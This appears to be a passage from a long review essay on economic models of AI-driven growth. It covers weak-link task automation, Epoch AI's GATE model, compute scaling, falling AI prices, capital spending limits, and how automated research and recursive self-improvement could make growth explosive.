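The estimates vary partly because of method. The average estimate was about 0.9 before Gechert and colleagues corrected for journals' preference for certain results and for weaknesses in study design. Researchers also differ in what they count as substitution. A factory with fixed machinery can hardly change its mix of workers and equipment within a year, but over a decade it can rebuild, and customers can switch to competitors that use fewer workers. Oberfield and Raval include such shifts between factories, which raises their figure.

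Jones and Tonetti need the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured for the whole economy. They argue that estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour set an upper limit on it, because firms also give more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. They use 0.3 and test values from 0.1 to 0.5. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for the steps of software production falls within that range, though it covers only one industry.

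A low elasticity between tasks does not rule out explosive growth. All these estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some of the work. When a machine can do a task completely, it replaces the worker one for one. If machines could do every task completely, capital could replace labour entirely, however hard it was to replace one task with another. The lower the elasticity, the more any unautomated task limits growth, so the forecast depends on how soon machines can do the last few.

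### What past automation implies

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti use past automation to estimate how quickly AI might replace labour. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several US industries and rate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did about a third of the private business sector's tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did, and about 4% in the computer industry.

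They combine these rates with official data on output and income to estimate that machines improve faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year across the private business sector. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later TFP growth would have disappeared, even though the machines already in use kept improving. The weak links soon limit the growth that comes from better machines on a fixed set of tasks, so continued growth depends on automating new ones.

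ChatGPT's ratings are the weakest part of the method. If the true pace of automation were half of what ChatGPT reported, the gap between machines and people would be 0.1 points instead of 3.6. With an elasticity of 0.5, automation would account for 134% of TFP growth, so everything else would have had to lower productivity. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. Their January 2026 draft put the gap at five points or more and had output 19% above its old trend by 2060, compared with 13% in the March draft.

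The projections of future growth add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. One projection uses the historical pace of the whole private sector, and the other uses the much faster pace of the computer industry.

At the private sector's pace, growth rises from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075. For the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever. At the computer industry's pace, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite just before 2060, unless people have to keep some essential tasks. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the fast version reaches 13%. *Weak Links and Limits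 to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that this happens by 2040.

These dates count from a simulation that begins around 2020, and the actual US economy has not been growing at 4.2%. The fast case is better read as income exploding about forty years after machines everywhere begin to improve as quickly as computers have. If that improvement began in 2027, income would explode in the 2060s.

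Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti approximate as

*(yearly improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth rate of output*

Growth explodes if this number is above 1. With people improving by 0.5% a year and output growing by 3%, the computer industry's pace gives about 2. The private sector's pace gives almost exactly 1, or 0.95 in the full calibration, which implies that growth would settle at 19% a year after a very long transition. This close to 1, small changes in the inputs have large effects. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead of 0.3 and nothing else changed, the number would be 1.3 and growth would explode. With an elasticity of 0.2, it would be 0.88 and growth would settle at about 7%. The model is therefore much more informative about the next forty years than about the long-run growth rate.

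Output can also grow a great deal even if some weak links are permanent. Suppose machines do the tasks that account for 95% of present spending, for free and without limit, and people do the other 5%. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output becomes 3.6 times as large if nobody changes jobs. If all workers, who now earn 60% of income, move to the remaining tasks and are equally good at them, twelve times as many people do those tasks, and output becomes about 43 times as large. Over fifty years, that would be growth of nearly 8% a year. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people become more productive, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

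### Whether AI will follow the old pattern

Critics accept most of this logic but question the speed. At the private sector's pace of automation, machines would need about 41 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do, or about 17 years at the computer industry's pace. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, predicts that AI and robots will outperform people by about 2030 at every task that growth depends on. Automating 95% of the remaining human tasks within a decade would require a rate of 30% a year, seven times the fastest rate that Jones and Tonetti measured in any industry.

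The case for such a jump is that earlier machines, such as the automatic elevator, each did one job, while a general AI system can learn many. Improving a language model speeds up translation, programming and customer service at the same time. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the industry, so they capture almost none of this effect, though their figures for software do show automation speeding up.

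Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, adds that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would direct research at the bottlenecks. Jones strengthens this objection by noting that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce, since a company that automated one would profit greatly. Coey also proposes adding digital workers that firms can accumulate by investing. That would change less than it seems to, because machines in the model can already replace workers completely at a given task. The model lacks machines that become good at a thousand tasks in the same year.

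Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. Nobody has yet measured how fast general AI systems take over whole tasks across the economy, so the historical rates remain the only ones based on data. They are a poor upper limit for office work, where AI has advanced quickly since 2023. But the evidence from firms does not support 30% a year either, since customer service agents finish only some chats alone and programmers' extra code produces few extra releases.

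In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil, who later led the work on GATE, and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case for explosive growth and about ten objections to it. According to Discover, they concluded that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, and about as likely as not by the end of the century. They thought slow progress on difficult tasks would probably delay it but not prevent it. They were less sure that this was also true of the need for people to supervise AI, and they put the chance of regulation blocking explosive growth at up to one in three.

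Those odds are the authors' judgement, and a probability of one half for the whole century is compatible with both of Jones and Tonetti's cases. Regulation deserves the weight they give it, because a law that requires a professional's approval creates a weak link that engineering cannot remove. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that England's bans on skilled workers leaving and on machine exports failed to keep its industrial technology at home. But those bans were meant to stop technology from spreading abroad, and a rule that a licensed person must approve work at home is much easier to enforce.

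Natural resources are another possible limit. Trammell and Korinek treat land as fixed in supply and assume an elasticity of substitution of one between land and everything else. Long-run growth is then TFP growth divided by the fixed factor's share of income. Today that factor is mostly labour, which receives about two-thirds of income, so TFP growth of 1% a year gives output growth of 1.5%. If machines replaced labour and only land were fixed, with 5% of income, the same TFP growth would give 20%. If land were harder to replace than this assumes, its share would rise and growth would slow.

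Energy use is far below the limit set by sunlight, at less than one five-thousandth of what reaches the Earth's surface. But if it rose in step with output at 30% a year, it would reach that limit in 32 years.

### Physical work

AI has advanced fastest at work done on a computer. Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work earns about a third of GDP. They calculate that doing all of it for free would raise GDP by 18%, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3 and no change in everyone else's work. If the displaced office workers moved to physical jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the gain would be nearly 80%. If they were half as productive, it would be about 50%. Either would be a large one-time gain, and continued growth would require machines to do the physical work too.

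Tasks that people do without thinking, such as walking across a cluttered room or folding a shirt, have long been hard for machines, while chess and algebra are comparatively easy. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, and a common explanation is that evolution had millions of years to refine our movement and vision. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some of these tasks for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and looking after a patient with dementia through a bad night.

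Bayesian Investor replies that software is no longer the main obstacle to general-purpose robots, because robots can now learn nearly as well as people. On this view, the remaining obstacles are ordinary hardware engineering and the expense of training. The blog cites recent experiments in which robots handled delicate objects. It also assumes that METR's trend in task length, which comes mostly from software tasks, will carry over to physical ones. METR's measurements don't test that assumption. Retrying a failed programming task takes a model about a second and costs almost nothing, whereas a failed physical task can injure someone, as when a robot drops a patient.

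Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which did well in a US government race in 2005, yet more than twenty years later most car journeys still have a human driver. Driving is also an unusually favourable case for automation, with marked roads, standard vehicles and a huge market. The delay came largely from rare situations and the consequences of mistakes, and both will matter for robots in homes and hospitals. Better AI may shorten the delay for those robots, since a robot that can understand unfamiliar situations needs less programming to handle them.

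Computing costs could also delay the use of robots. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, cites rough estimates that skilled physical tasks need between a hundred and ten million times as many calculations per second as reasoning tasks. If the cost of computing fell by 22% a year, the pace that Besiroglu and Hobbhahn estimated, it would take between 19 and 65 years for the computing for physical tasks to cost as little as it does for reasoning tasks today. A robot only has to cost less than the worker it replaces, so it would be competitive sooner. Better software could also reduce the calculations it needs. The estimates are a reason to expect robots to come after office AI, but they are too rough to show how long after.

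### Wages when compute can do any job

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) describes an economy in which AI can do any job, given enough compute. As Bara summarises it, wages approach the cost of the compute that would do the same work. If the compute for an hour of translation costs $4, no employer has a reason to pay a translator more than $4 an hour for equivalent work. The wage need not be low, because great demand for compute in medical research, for example, might raise that cost to $100, and the translator could then charge nearly that much.

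Workers' share of income would fall towards zero in either case, because compute keeps growing and the number of people hardly does. People would earn 10% of the income from work if machines did nine times as much work as all humans together, and 0.1% if machines did 999 times as much.

In the example with the $150,000 worker, wages fall from $90,000 to $17,000 as the machine's cost drops to $12,000, even though the economy is by then growing by 30% a year. Cheap machines compete with the worker and also draw investment away from the equipment that made the worker productive. Under Trammell and Korinek's formula, if capital earns 40% of income outside these machines and the machines become 10% more productive each year, general TFP has to grow by more than 4% a year for wages to rise again. That is several times its usual rate, though research by AI might raise TFP growth.

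The outcome is very different if machines can do almost all tasks but not every one. When people keep some essential tasks and the elasticity is below one, workers eventually receive nearly all income in Jones and Tonetti's model, because their work is the only thing still scarce. At an elasticity of exactly one, Bara finds that workers keep a constant share of income, equal to the weight of the tasks they still do. Whether workers as a group receive almost none or almost all of a very large income could therefore depend on the last few percent of tasks.

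The same holds within single occupations. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. Reading scans is one of several tasks in the job, and a radiologist who spends less time on it can see more patients. Jones expects Uber drivers to fare worse, since a self-driving car does almost everything they are paid for.

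Some human work might survive full automation because customers want a person to do it. Trammell and Korinek report this conjecture by Korinek, who mentions childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the supervision of AI itself. Such preferences could slow the growth of living standards even while industry grows explosively. In one model they review, machines build all the machines, but consumer goods and services still need people, and the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is one. If capital earns 40% of income in the consumer sector and the stock of machines grows by 20% a year, consumption grows by 8% a year.

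## What more computing power buys, and what it costs

Most models of full automation assume a date when machines can do the last human tasks. Some projections instead calculate that date from the growth of computing power, using a loop in which investment buys compute, more compute improves capability, greater capability automates more tasks, and automation leads to more investment. Researchers have measured the first two steps reasonably well, but nobody has measured how capability translates into automated tasks across the whole economy.

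### Diminishing returns and steady progress

Developers use compute first to train a model and then to run it. They train it only once, because they can copy the finished model freely, but running it takes compute every time someone uses it.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind in 2022, found that a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as training compute grows. AI researchers call such regularities scaling laws. They typically have the form

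*error = constant × compute^(−b)*

where *b* is small, so each tenfold increase in compute removes the same modest fraction of the remaining error. Test scores follow a related pattern. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, cite evidence that the odds of a correct answer rise by a fixed factor each time compute multiplies by a fixed factor. The table below assumes that ten times the compute cuts the error by 10% and triples the odds.

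| Training compute | Prediction error | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 75% |
| 100 | 81 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 73 | 96% |

In this example, halving the error takes nearly four million times as much compute. A developer whose compute grew by a fixed amount each year would soon make very little progress. Exponential growth in compute keeps improvement steady, so if compute grows tenfold every year, the error falls by 10% every year.

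Compute has in fact grown almost that fast. According to figures cited by Korinek and Suh, the amount that developers used to train leading models doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year, in the decade to 2024. Studies cited in *GATE* find that better algorithms also halve the compute needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. Researchers combine the two trends into "effective compute", which counts a calculation for more when algorithms use it better. On these figures, effective compute grew seven- to tenfold a year.

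### How GATE turns compute into growth

Epoch AI's GATE model follows every step from investment to output. It starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion a year, of which $200 billion is spent on compute. A dollar's worth of chips performs about 10¹⁸ operations (single additions or multiplications) a year, and the largest training run so far used 5 × 10²⁵. A hypothetical planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into better chips and algorithms. Chips initially improve by 27.5% a year and algorithms by 70%. Doubling the research budget speeds up improvement by only about 10%.

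Buying chips quickly costs more. Under the default settings, adding 10% to the world's stock of compute in one year costs about a third more than the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. The stock also loses 30% of its capacity each year to wear and obsolescence.

The model then converts compute into the share of tasks AI can do. That share starts at 10% and stays there until the effective compute behind the largest AI model reaches about 4 × 10³⁰ operations. Each tenfold increase after that adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do all tasks at 3 × 10³⁶. Letting an AI model work longer on a problem can partly replace training. Up to a limit, running it a hundred times longer is equivalent to making its training run ten times larger.

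The threshold for full automation comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who based her estimates partly on the computation in the human brain and in evolution. Epoch AI considers it highly uncertain and lets users choose any value from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. Cotra also estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in the first 30 years of life, a fiftieth of the number used in the largest training run by 2025. Since the model trained in that run could not do everything a 30-year-old can, either current training methods are much less efficient than the brain, or the number of operations is a poor guide to what learning requires.

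AI also needs compute to do tasks after training. Under GATE's default settings, replacing one worker takes chips worth a tenth of a cent on the easiest task and $1 million on the hardest, at early-2025 prices. The average is about $48,000 for a worker who divides their time evenly among all tasks. In Trammell and Korinek's model, machines at that price make growth much faster, but they lose only 5% of their value a year.

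Finally, GATE combines the tasks into output with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, twice the value Jones and Tonetti use. Epoch AI took the 0.6 from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, which Jones and Tonetti regard as an upper limit for substitution between tasks.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that world growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and that it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70%. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more.

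The high growth at 30% automation comes largely from how quickly automation happens. If AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to doing 30%, at no cost and without limit, and workers move freely to the remaining tasks, GATE's elasticity of substitution between tasks implies that output rises by 51% if other capital stays the same and by 89% if it grows in step with output. The 51% gain amounts to growth of 15% a year if it takes three years, but 2% a year if it takes twenty. With an elasticity of 0.3 and other capital still fixed, the total gain would be 26% instead of 51%.

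GATE produces the fast version because its planner invests heavily, spending $25 trillion in 2025 alone. Potlogea and Ho explain that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so a planner who knows full automation will work gains an enormous amount by bringing it forward. The four largest US technology investors together spent about $410 billion in 2025, roughly a sixtieth of the planner's figure.

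Potlogea and Ho call the default growth path, which reaches 23% in 2027, "far too aggressive to be plausible", so they tried three more cautious assumptions. Investors capture only part of the benefit of research, there is a 50% chance that AI never automates more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose their tasks never find other work. With all three, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks. The first two reduce the planner's initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%.

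They can't say why actual investment is so much lower. Possible reasons include expected regulation and taxes, and uncertainty about the cost of automating physical work. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it seems at least as likely that the model is wrong. Technology companies and their investors have strong reasons to find profitable projects, and a sixtyfold shortfall is hard to explain by caution alone.

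GATE also leaves out robots, shortages of training data, companies with market power and the delay while firms learn to use AI. But it has no general productivity growth either, so AI can't speed up research outside its own field. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people shouldn't be confident that explosive growth will happen or that it won't. The model supports that conclusion reasonably well, but it is weak evidence that explosive growth would come in any particular year.

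### Where the 18% comes from

Korinek and Suh assume that the difficulty of the tasks machines can do grows by a constant percentage each year, in line with past trends in computing, rather than modelling the decision to invest in AI. They break work into pieces much smaller than those in a job description. Teaching economic theory, for example, includes recalling the theories, preparing slides and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. Each piece takes a certain amount of compute, and machines take over the least demanding first. In this framework, new kinds of work only recombine old pieces, so they don't give people lasting protection from automation.

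Computing improves exponentially in all four of their scenarios, but the outcomes differ widely. In one, there is no limit to how much compute a task can require. Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows by 2% a year. In two others, the finite capacity of the human brain limits how much compute a task can require, and machines reach that limit after twenty years in one and five in the other. In the last, machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail of tasks remains, perhaps because law or custom reserves them for people. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek summarises the scenarios and identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between them.

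Korinek and Acemoglu also disagree here. AI Frontiers describes Korinek as treating difficulty as a continuum, on which a harder task needs more compute. In Acemoglu's view, hard tasks lack a clear measure of success, and more compute doesn't supply one. Recent progress doesn't settle the question, because it has come largely on work with checkable answers.

The 18% is the growth rate after machines have made workers and capital interchangeable. With the starting capital stock, this happens once machines can do 82% of tasks. The long-run formula is

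*growth = (yearly output per unit of capital − depreciation − impatience) ÷ preference for steady consumption*

and Korinek and Suh's values give (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 2, or 0.18. Compute does not appear in it. More compute brings automation sooner, but the growth rate afterwards depends on how much capital produces and how much people save.

Households in this economy end up saving 56% of output. If they saved 25%, about what the United States invests today, growth would be 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 2.5%. The model assumes that each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, compared with about 29 cents in the US economy. At 30 cents, with its other assumptions unchanged, the model gives growth of 8%. The 18% growth rate therefore depends as much on ordinary assumptions about saving and capital as on assumptions about AI.

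### Whether AI is getting cheaper

In GATE, chip and algorithm improvements together cut the cost of a unit of effective compute by a factor of about 2.2 each year. Market prices are a rough check on that rate.

Gundlach and colleagues studied what it cost to run AI models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (the chunks of text by which AI companies bill) each model used by the lowest price on offer. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold each year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper chips and competition. Costs fell much faster for strong models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, they fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

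Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. On the science test, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead measures how much prices have fallen across the whole market. From January 2025 to July 2026, the posted prices of existing models fell only 7% a year, since companies rarely cut them much. Adjusted for quality, prices fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of that fall comes from new models that offer more capability at similar prices. It came in bursts, and the quality-adjusted index did not fall at all between January and July 2026.

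Even the 40% depends on benchmarks that may have leaked into the models' training data. When Zhu drops six suspect tests, the ranking of models hardly changes, but the estimated fall in price shrinks by roughly half under two of three statistical treatments. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and contaminated tests can distort that gap without changing the ranking.

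Prices per token can also mislead, because newer models often use more tokens. If tokens become 40% cheaper and a model uses twice as many, the same task costs 20% more. The price of a completed task is therefore the better measure, but the evidence on it conflicts. Emberson and Roodman (2026), whose work Zhu discusses, estimate that this price has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's data do not establish any quality-adjusted fall.

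Zhu accepts that these data can't test Emberson and Roodman's result. The token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, applied to all earlier months, and cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Emberson and Roodman's data. The two methods also describe different customers. Someone who wants last year's capability and always switches to the cheapest supplier has seen very large savings, while someone who always buys the newest model may be paying more per task than before.

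The second customer, who needs the newest models, matters a great deal for growth. Jones and Tonetti found that most past productivity growth depended on automating new tasks, and new tasks usually need the newest models. Those models become cheap fairly quickly. If prices fall fivefold each year, a task that costs $1,000 today will cost $8 in three years. GATE's 2.2-fold fall lies between Zhu's figure, which is equivalent to 1.7-fold, and the five- to tenfold fall in Gundlach's study. GATE's extreme results must therefore come mainly from how it models investment and the link between compute and tasks.

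### How long spending can keep rising

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. If their spending kept growing at that rate, 77% a year, it would reach $7.1 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of US GDP. The whole country now invests roughly a quarter of its GDP. By 2033 the four companies would be spending more than US GDP.

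Even on this path, the four companies would spend less than some projections require. The substantial scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues requires about $16 trillion of additional capital by 2030. The four companies would spend about $7.9 trillion from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, before allowing for chips that wear out, and other investors would have to provide the rest.

Spending on AI can't outgrow the economy forever. The next table uses GATE's defaults to show how slower spending growth would slow automation. It starts when AI's share of tasks begins to rise above 10% and keeps chips and algorithms improving at their initial rates. The last two rows also hold the share of compute used for training constant.

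| Path of compute | Effective compute multiplies each year by | Extra tasks automated each year | Years from 10% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute quadruples every year, as in the past decade | 6.8 | 13 points | 7 |
| Spending rises by 77% a year | 3.8 | 9 points | 10 |
| Spending stays constant | 2.2 | 5 points | 18 |

The first row would require spending on training to triple every year. If total spending grows by 77%, developers can keep up the old pace only by giving training a growing share of their chips, which leaves a smaller share for paying customers.

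Constant spending would slow automation without stopping it. But the last row is probably too optimistic, because a flat research budget would also slow the improvement of chips and algorithms.

The table also shows why forecasters who disagree widely about the compute needed for full automation can still predict fairly similar dates. Epoch AI's range, from 10³³ to 10⁴¹, covers a factor of 100 million. Effective compute grows by that factor in about 14 years if spending rises by 77% a year, or 24 years if spending stays constant.

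### Power, chips and finance

If a gigawatt of AI data-centre capacity costs $50 billion, chips included, the $7.1 trillion projected for 2030 would buy about 140 gigawatts in that year alone, equal to more than a quarter of average US electricity use. GATE includes a distant limit on how much heat the planet can absorb, but no separate limit on power supply. Epoch AI lists adding one among the improvements it would like to make.

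The GATE paper cites a study of 635 projects, which found that a new chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production. More money can start more factories but can't do much to shorten that wait, so companies must order capacity well before they know whether customers will pay for it.

Finance may become a limit sooner. If chips lose 30% of their value a year and investors want a 10% return, each dollar of equipment has to earn about 40 cents a year. On the 77% path, the four companies would own about $6.6 trillion of equipment at the end of 2029, which would have to earn $2.6 trillion a year. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled every year, it would reach $3.5 trillion by then. If both spent the same share of revenue on compute as Anthropic does now, about $2.1 trillion would go to compute, roughly four-fifths of what the equipment would have to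 earn. If revenue grew 1.7-fold a year instead, only about $0.4 trillion would. The comparison is rough, since some of the equipment serves advertising, shopping and other software, and other AI developers also buy compute. But investors are unlikely to keep funding 77% annual growth in spending for long unless AI revenue grows at least as fast.

People who expect explosive growth reply that if AI raises output, the additional output can pay for more power stations, factories and chips, as it does in GATE. This effect is real but weak at ordinary growth rates, because once AI takes a stable share of GDP, spending on it can grow only as fast as GDP. With GDP growth of 2%, automation would be almost as fast as in the bottom row of the table. Even with growth of 20% a year, effective compute would multiply by only 2.6 a year, and automation would rise by about 6 points a year instead of 5.

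Resources in fixed supply limit growth more severely. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh assume that a tenth of income goes to a fixed resource such as minerals. Capital eventually stops accumulating and the economy stops growing, even though machines can do nearly everything. That result depends on their assumption that technology improves only through automation. With TFP growth of 1% a year, Trammell and Korinek's formula for a fixed resource gives long-run growth of 10%.

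Faster progress in chips and algorithms would speed up automation more than higher output would. If algorithms became five times as efficient each year instead of 1.7 times, effective compute would grow 6.4-fold a year even with constant spending, nearly as much as in the top row. Whether AI can speed up progress that much depends on how well it can do research and on whether researchers run short of compute for their experiments.

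## AI that speeds up research

Savings on existing tasks raise output but not its long-run growth rate. The same is true of buying more machines while people still do part of the work. Lasting growth in output per person depends on a steady flow of better methods and products, and a lasting rise in the growth rate requires that flow to speed up.

New ideas can sustain growth because any number of people can use the same idea at once. A tractor ploughs one field at a time, but farmers can use a better way of ploughing in every field as soon as they learn it.

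### The ideas production function

Economists describe the link between research and discovery with an ideas production function. The form below follows a 1995 model by Charles Jones:

*new ideas a year = constant × research effort^λ × existing ideas^φ*

Economists usually use TFP to measure the stock of existing ideas. The exponent λ is normally below one because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number leads to less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent φ is positive if old discoveries help people make new ones, and negative if researchers made the easy discoveries first and the remaining ones are harder.

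The growth rate of ideas is the number of new ideas each year divided by the existing stock. Whether growth speeds up depends on the elasticity of new ideas to existing ideas, which is the percentage by which yearly new ideas rise when the stock is 1% larger. This elasticity equals φ if research effort is fixed. If a larger stock also increases research effort, for example because better algorithms make AI researchers more productive, the total elasticity includes that effect.

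The table starts with a stock of 1 that is growing at a rate of 10% a year.

| Total elasticity | Stock after 10 years | After 15 years | After 20 years | Growth rate after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 5.7% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 16 | infinite | 40% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the stock of discoveries raises yearly discoveries by only 41%, so growth fades. At 1.5, doubling the stock raises them by 183%, and growth accelerates until the formula gives an infinite stock. Steady exponential growth needs an elasticity of exactly one, which nothing in the model guarantees. With a value just below one, growth can look exponential for a long time. At 0.95, growth that starts at 10% a year would still be 6.7% after a century.

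### What steady progress has cost

Technology in the richest countries has improved at a roughly constant rate for more than a century. That looks like an elasticity of one, but the number of researchers has risen greatly over the same period. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of research effort with the progress it produced. The ratio is the return to research:

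*return to research = growth of ideas ÷ growth of research effort*

When growth is steady, technology grows by λ ÷ (1 − φ) percent for each 1% growth in research effort. Trammell and Korinek put Bloom and colleagues' estimate of this ratio at about one third for the economy as a whole. Each 1% improvement in technology then takes 3% more research effort, and doubling the level of technology takes eight times as much effort. If λ is one, φ is −2, so a fixed number of researchers would make only a quarter as many discoveries a year once the level of technology had doubled. On this estimate, growth has stayed constant only because countries kept hiring more researchers.

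Returns differ widely between industries. Chips have become twice as efficient about every 18 months, but keeping up that pace has meant doubling the research workforce every seven and a half years. The return is about 5, because efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the workforce. This probably overstates what chip researchers achieved alone, because they also benefited from progress in other industries.

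The figure of one third may also be too low for AI. As countries hired more researchers, their average ability probably fell. Ekerdt and Wu, whose 2024 study Trammell and Korinek cite, estimate a return of about three fifths after correcting for this. A company that automates research avoids the problem because it can run as many copies of its best model as its computers allow.

### When automated research makes growth explosive

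If AI takes over all research but people still do essential work in production, research effort grows with the stock of machines, which grows with output. According to Trammell and Korinek, growth then becomes explosive only if the return to research is above one. At a return of one third, long-run growth still depends on population, and fully automating research raises it only from a third of population growth to a half. With the population growing by 1% a year, that is an increase from 0.33% to 0.5%.

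The transition could still be dramatic. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The estimate is based on the chips' computing capacity and the number of calculations the brain performs. The chips' total computing capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. If total research effort rose tenfold and then stayed there, a return of one third would eventually make the stock of ideas 2.2 times as large, before counting any further feedback. This very large level effect would be spread over decades.

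Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) found a weaker condition for explosive growth when machines do part of the work in both production and research. In their model, better ideas raise output, part of the additional output pays for more machines, and some of the machines do research. Once investment has caught up, a 1% improvement in ideas raises output by 1.67%. Their condition, as Trammell and Korinek derive it, amounts to

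*machines' share of research × return to research > labour's share of production*

With a return of one third, the left side can't exceed one third even if machines do all the research, so growth would explode only if labour's share of production also fell below one third. With a return of three fifths, fully automating research would put today's economy exactly on the threshold. Past returns are uncertain enough to change whether full automation would bring the economy to that point.

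The condition also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one in both sectors. If some tasks are weak links that limit output, growth can explode only if firms keep automating more tasks.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis to many research fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips speed up software research. This technological loop adds to the economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns.

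Two fields can therefore cross the threshold together even if neither could alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in either software or chips raises yearly discoveries by 0.6% in the same field and by 0.5% in the other. Each field alone has an elasticity of 0.6, so its progress would fade. If both improve by 1%, discoveries in each rise by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research leads to infinite output within six years. The 5% is a modest assumption, but the six years begin only once software research needs no people, and no laboratory claims to have reached that point. Bottlenecks do not change the result if automation advances fast enough, which models of weak links in production also imply. The model shows that a strong feedback loop in software research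 could spread to the whole economy.

### The feedback loop inside AI laboratories

Such a loop would probably appear first in the companies that build AI, because their models already write code and run experiments for the next generation. People call this recursive self-improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

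Their core loop runs from research to algorithms, from algorithms to capability, and from capability back to research. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute, and the more capable model makes researchers more productive. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loop, in which revenue pays for more chips and data, out of their calibration because they expect it to be slower. Progress in the core loop sustains its own acceleration if

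*return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1*

They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return to research of one. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, and a 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) adds about 6.5 points. As a rough check, the index has risen by about 14 points a year, which at this rate would take an 8.6-fold yearly increase in effective compute. This is within the sevenfold to tenfold range of earlier estimates.

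The missing number is how much each point of capability adds to research effort. With a return of one, it has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, to make up for the greater difficulty of the next discovery. A 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.065 points, which at 15% per point adds 1% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

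Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity has been at most about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% a point. On this evidence, AI progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration, though Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising.

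### How fragile the calibration is

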